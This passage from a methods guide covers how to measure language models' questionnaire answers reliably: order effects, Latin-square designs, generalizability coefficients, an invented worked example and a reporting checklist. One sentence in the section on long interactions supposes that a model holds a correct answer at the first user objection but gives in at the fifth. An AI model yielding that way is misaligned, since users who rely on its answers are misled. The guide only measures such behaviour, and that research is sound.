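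Each batch should mix items likely to get a yes with items likely to get a no, in an irregular order. Temkit recommends mixing them for studies that must batch, but warns that answers still drift from those given in a fresh context, even when the history is evenly split between yes and no.

The data file should record each item's position and neighboring items, because nobody can identify an order effect afterward without them. Xie and Alanwar recommend reporting how many decisions differ between batched and single-item presentation, how many differ between two random sets of batches, and how many change after a trivial edit, such as renaming the item labels. None of these counts requires an answer key, so they also work for personality items.

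### What randomizing the order can and cannot do

Suppose a model rates a statement 3.0 when it appears alone. In a battery, the rating averages 3.5 across item orders, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average over ten random orders has a standard error of 0.4/√10, or about 0.13, and the average over a thousand has a standard error of about 0.01. Adding orders therefore gives a more precise estimate of 3.5 but doesn't correct the shift from 3.0. Randomization averages out the differences between orders but keeps any shift they all share, so detecting that shift requires comparing the battery average with the rating the statement gets alone.

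A fixed order has neither benefit. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave every model the items in their original order in each of several independent runs. Every run therefore repeats the same order effects, and because models respond to them differently, using the same sequence for all models does not ensure a fair comparison. One model's answers may move toward an earlier answer while another's move away from it, and the difference would look like a difference in personality.

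A balanced Latin square covers the possible orders more evenly than a few random ones. In a Latin square, each item appears once in every order and once in every position. Drug trials in which each patient takes several treatments in turn use a special version, the Williams square, because one treatment may still be working when the next begins. *IMI2-PainCare-BioPain-RCT3*, a trial of three pain drugs and a placebo, is an example. This is a Williams square for four items:

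| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

To build a balanced Latin square for an even number of items n, the researcher numbers the items and writes the first order as 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous order, with n becoming 1. An odd number of items requires two squares, as *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)* explains for its drug trial.

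In the square, each item directly follows every other item exactly once. This balances first-order carry-over, which *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines as the lingering effect of the immediately preceding treatment. Each order in this square is also the reverse of another, so every item comes before every other item in two of the four orders.

It does not balance effects over longer distances. For example, A is never exactly two places before C. This limitation is more serious with models than with drugs because all the earlier answers stay in the model's context.

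Balancing an effect also does not remove it. Suppose A raises the next answer by 0.4 points and the other items have no effect. B, C and D each directly follow A in one order out of four, so their averages rise by 0.1. A never follows itself, so its average stays the same and is 0.1 points too low relative to the others. In a drug trial, researchers can correct this by giving the same treatment twice in a row, but asking a model the same question twice in a row would mostly show whether it repeats itself. In sequential administration, the first column still provides a check, because a model answers the first item before seeing any others.

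A 40-item questionnaire would need 40 orders. One alternative is to balance types of items instead of individual items. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, in which people rated 372 sentences, used a Williams design to balance transitions between sentence types. Another alternative is to run each random order both forward and backward. Each item in a pair then comes first equally often, but items near the middle stay there.

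### Generalizability theory

A researcher who has varied items, formats and orders can estimate how much each contributes to the scores by using generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s. The theory treats a score as one of many that the researcher could have obtained under other conditions. Each kind of condition, such as the format, is called a facet.

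The theory splits the variance of the scores into parts. The model part consists of differences between models that hold in every condition. The item, format and order parts come from effects that shift all models' scores equally, as when a battery raises every score by 0.5. The interactions come from effects that differ between models, as when a battery raises one model's score and lowers another's. The residual contains sampling noise and whatever the other parts leave out.

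The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variance in the models' average scores comes from the model part. Let V stand for variance and n for the number of items, formats, orders or repeats. If the residual includes the more complicated interactions, then

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × item)/n(items) + V(model × format)/n(formats) + V(model × order)/n(orders) + V(residual)/N]

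where N is the number of answers per model. G runs from 0 to 1. The item, format and order parts do not appear in the formula because they don't change how the models compare. They do matter for an absolute claim, such as "this model scores above 4". For such claims, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) uses a second coefficient, the index of dependability, which counts them as error.

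The coefficients below use invented values for the five variances in the formula: 0.10 for model, 0.40 for model × item, 0.12 for model × format, 0.02 for model × order and 0.60 for the residual.

| Design | G |
|---|---|
| 20 items, 1 format, 2 option orders, 5 repeats | 0.40 |
| The same with 50 repeats | 0.40 |
| The same with 40 items and 5 repeats | 0.41 |
| The same with 20 items, 3 formats and 5 repeats | 0.58 |

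Running ten times as many repeats barely reduces the error, because noise was already a tiny share of it. Adding two formats reduces it much more. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses projections like these to determine whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

A study with only one format cannot separate the model part from the model × format interaction, so it would estimate a model part of 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. Its G would be 0.22/0.253 = 0.87, which looks excellent, but G would be only 0.40 for claims that extend to other formats. If the researcher only wants to make claims about the format tested, 0.87 is the right figure. This is another reason to state the reference format at the beginning.

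Repeating a measurement with the same prompt can be even more misleading. In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability was 1.000, but it would have been the same if the scores had been wrong. The paper recommends varying the prompt's wording as a separate facet.

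Hung applied the theory to real answers to assess how reliably a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes could be measured. With five formats and five repeats, G was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. This last figure is extrapolated from five models and five formats, two of which were nearly identical, but adding formats clearly helps more than adding repeats.

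Hung also ran the analysis on 200 simulated datasets with no format effect. On average, the analysis still attributed 28% of the differences between models to the format, compared with 88% in the real data. Small designs can produce an apparent format effect by chance, so this kind of simulation is a useful check.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) cites the usual thresholds for G, which are 0.80 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. A low G can result from small differences between models rather than a noisy test. One safety measure in the paper had a G of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

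The best-known figure for safety tests is Gringras's G of 0.251. It applies to the average safety scores of five models, each taken over four benchmarks and four configurations (three scaffolds and direct use). Lasting differences between models had a variance of about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A G of 0.251 then implies that the error in a model's average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The choice of benchmarks and configurations therefore affected a model's average more than lasting differences between models did. The main source of error was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

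The 95% confidence interval for this G runs from 0 to 0.879. Gringras obtained it by repeatedly drawing five models at random, with replacement, from the five tested. With so few models, including or omitting one can change the estimated differences completely. The estimate was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 in an analysis that included a sixth model. Given these data, the average score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable for comparing models, so a decision to release a model should not depend on it.

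### A worked example

In this invented study, a researcher compares Model A and Model B on 40 statements, 20 about caution and 20 about candor. Half of each set is reversed. The models reply in words on a five-point scale, so there are no labels to vary. The researcher uses three formats (single-item, sequential and battery), lists the options in two orders and repeats everything five times. In the sequential and battery formats, each repeat has a new random item order.

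The study produces 2 × 40 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 answers, but the number of calls depends on the format.

| Format | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 2 models × 40 items × 2 option orders × 5 repeats | 800 |
| Sequential | The same, as 20 conversations of 40 turns | 800 |
| Battery | 2 models × 2 option orders × 5 repeats | 20 |
| Total | | 1,620 |

After reversing the scores of the reversed items and averaging over option orders and repeats, the researcher gets these results:

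| Score | Single-item | Sequential | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, Model A | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Caution, Model B | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Caution, A minus B | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Candor, Model A | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Candor, Model B | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Candor, A minus B | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The format shift is the battery score minus the single-item score. The shift in caution is +0.4 for Model A and +0.3 for Model B, and the shift in candor is +0.2 for Model A and +0.8 for Model B. An overall average of about 0.4 would hide that Model B's candor score moved four times as much as Model A's.

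To estimate the uncertainty in the largest shift, the researcher calculates the shift separately for each of the 20 candor items. If the 20 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6/√20 = 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 1.1.

The caution ranking stays the same when the format changes. If the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 0.7 across items, each gap in the table has a margin of error of about ±0.33, so Model A is clearly more cautious in all three formats.

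The candor ranking depends on the format. With single items, the interval for the gap runs from −0.13 to +0.53, so neither model has a clear lead. With a battery, it runs from −0.73 to −0.07, and a researcher who used only batteries would report that Model B is more candid. The formats might disagree by chance, so the researcher should test the change in the gap directly. The change is 0.6 points, and if its standard deviation across items is 0.8, its interval runs from 0.23 to 0.97. That interval excludes zero, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. If single items are the reference format, the researcher should report finding no clear difference in candor and add that a battery favors Model B.

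Option order could also have changed the measured difference between the models. Suppose Model A's single-item candor score of 3.6 is the average of 3.5 with one option order and 3.7 with the other, and Model B's score of 3.4 is the average of 3.3 and 3.5. A researcher who used a different order for each model would have found either a tie at 3.5 or a gap of 0.4 (3.7 and 3.3), depending on which model got which order.

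These intervals treat the items as independent, but in a battery, one unusual response can shift all 40 answers. The researcher should therefore also compare the ten batteries from each model and use wider intervals if they differ a lot. The study cannot provide a useful G because it covers only two models, even fewer than Gringras's five.

### What the protocol costs and what it can miss

Each new facet multiplies the number of answers. Adding a second system prompt to the worked example would double the number to 4,800. It is cheaper to ask all the items singly and use the other formats only for the random subset. It also helps to run one complete repeat of every condition before starting the next, because if the money runs out, the study loses whole repeats and has no gaps elsewhere. Hung ordered the calls this way for that reason.

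The sequential format uses the most input tokens. If the instructions take 200 tokens, each item 15 and each answer 5, the worked example uses about 172,000 input tokens for single items, 484,000 for sequential administration and 16,000 for batteries. Caching reduces how much of the sequential input must be reprocessed, since each turn begins with the same text as the previous one.

Testing each item in a fresh context misses behavior that appears only in long interactions. A model might hold to a correct answer when a user objects once but give in at the fifth objection. In an earlier example, models playing patients reported more severe symptoms as a neutral conversation went on. For claims about such behavior, the reference format should be a long conversation. The researcher should run many separate conversations, because answers from the same one are not independent observations.

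The researcher then has to decide whether to let the model write its own earlier replies in each conversation or to script them. If the model writes them, the conversations are realistic, but they may soon differ too much to compare. If the researcher writes them, every conversation has the same history, but the model may have to continue from something it would almost never have written. Using both methods on a few conversations would show whether the choice affects the results.

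Reversing an item can change its meaning. A very diligent respondent could agree with both "I finish what I start" and "I do not always finish what I start", even though they look like opposites. A natural opposite, such as "I leave things unfinished", is usually safer than adding "not", but it can also introduce a new idea. For example, "I keep quiet when I disagree" is a better reversal of "I say so when I disagree" than "I agree with people to please them", which adds a motive.

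A model may agree with both a statement and its reversal because of response bias or because the reversal is faulty. Response bias should affect most pairs, while a faulty reversal should mainly affect the pair it belongs to. Researchers can look for pairs that stand out and test their wording on people before removing or rewriting them.

### Reporting checklist

- The quantity to be estimated, the reference format and the smallest shift that matters, with the date on which the researcher fixed them
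- The exact model version, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting
- The full text of a prompt in each format, and the rule that turns replies into scores
- The option orders and labels, with results for each version as well as the average
- The number of refusals and unusable replies for each model and format
- The share of saturated items, if the scores come from token probabilities
- The number of reversed items, and the results for reversed and other items separately
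- For shared contexts, the item orders, slots and neighbors, and the share of answers that differ from single-item answers
- The format shift for each model, with a confidence interval, and any ranking that changes
- If the report includes G, the facets and the number of models behind it, with a confidence interval
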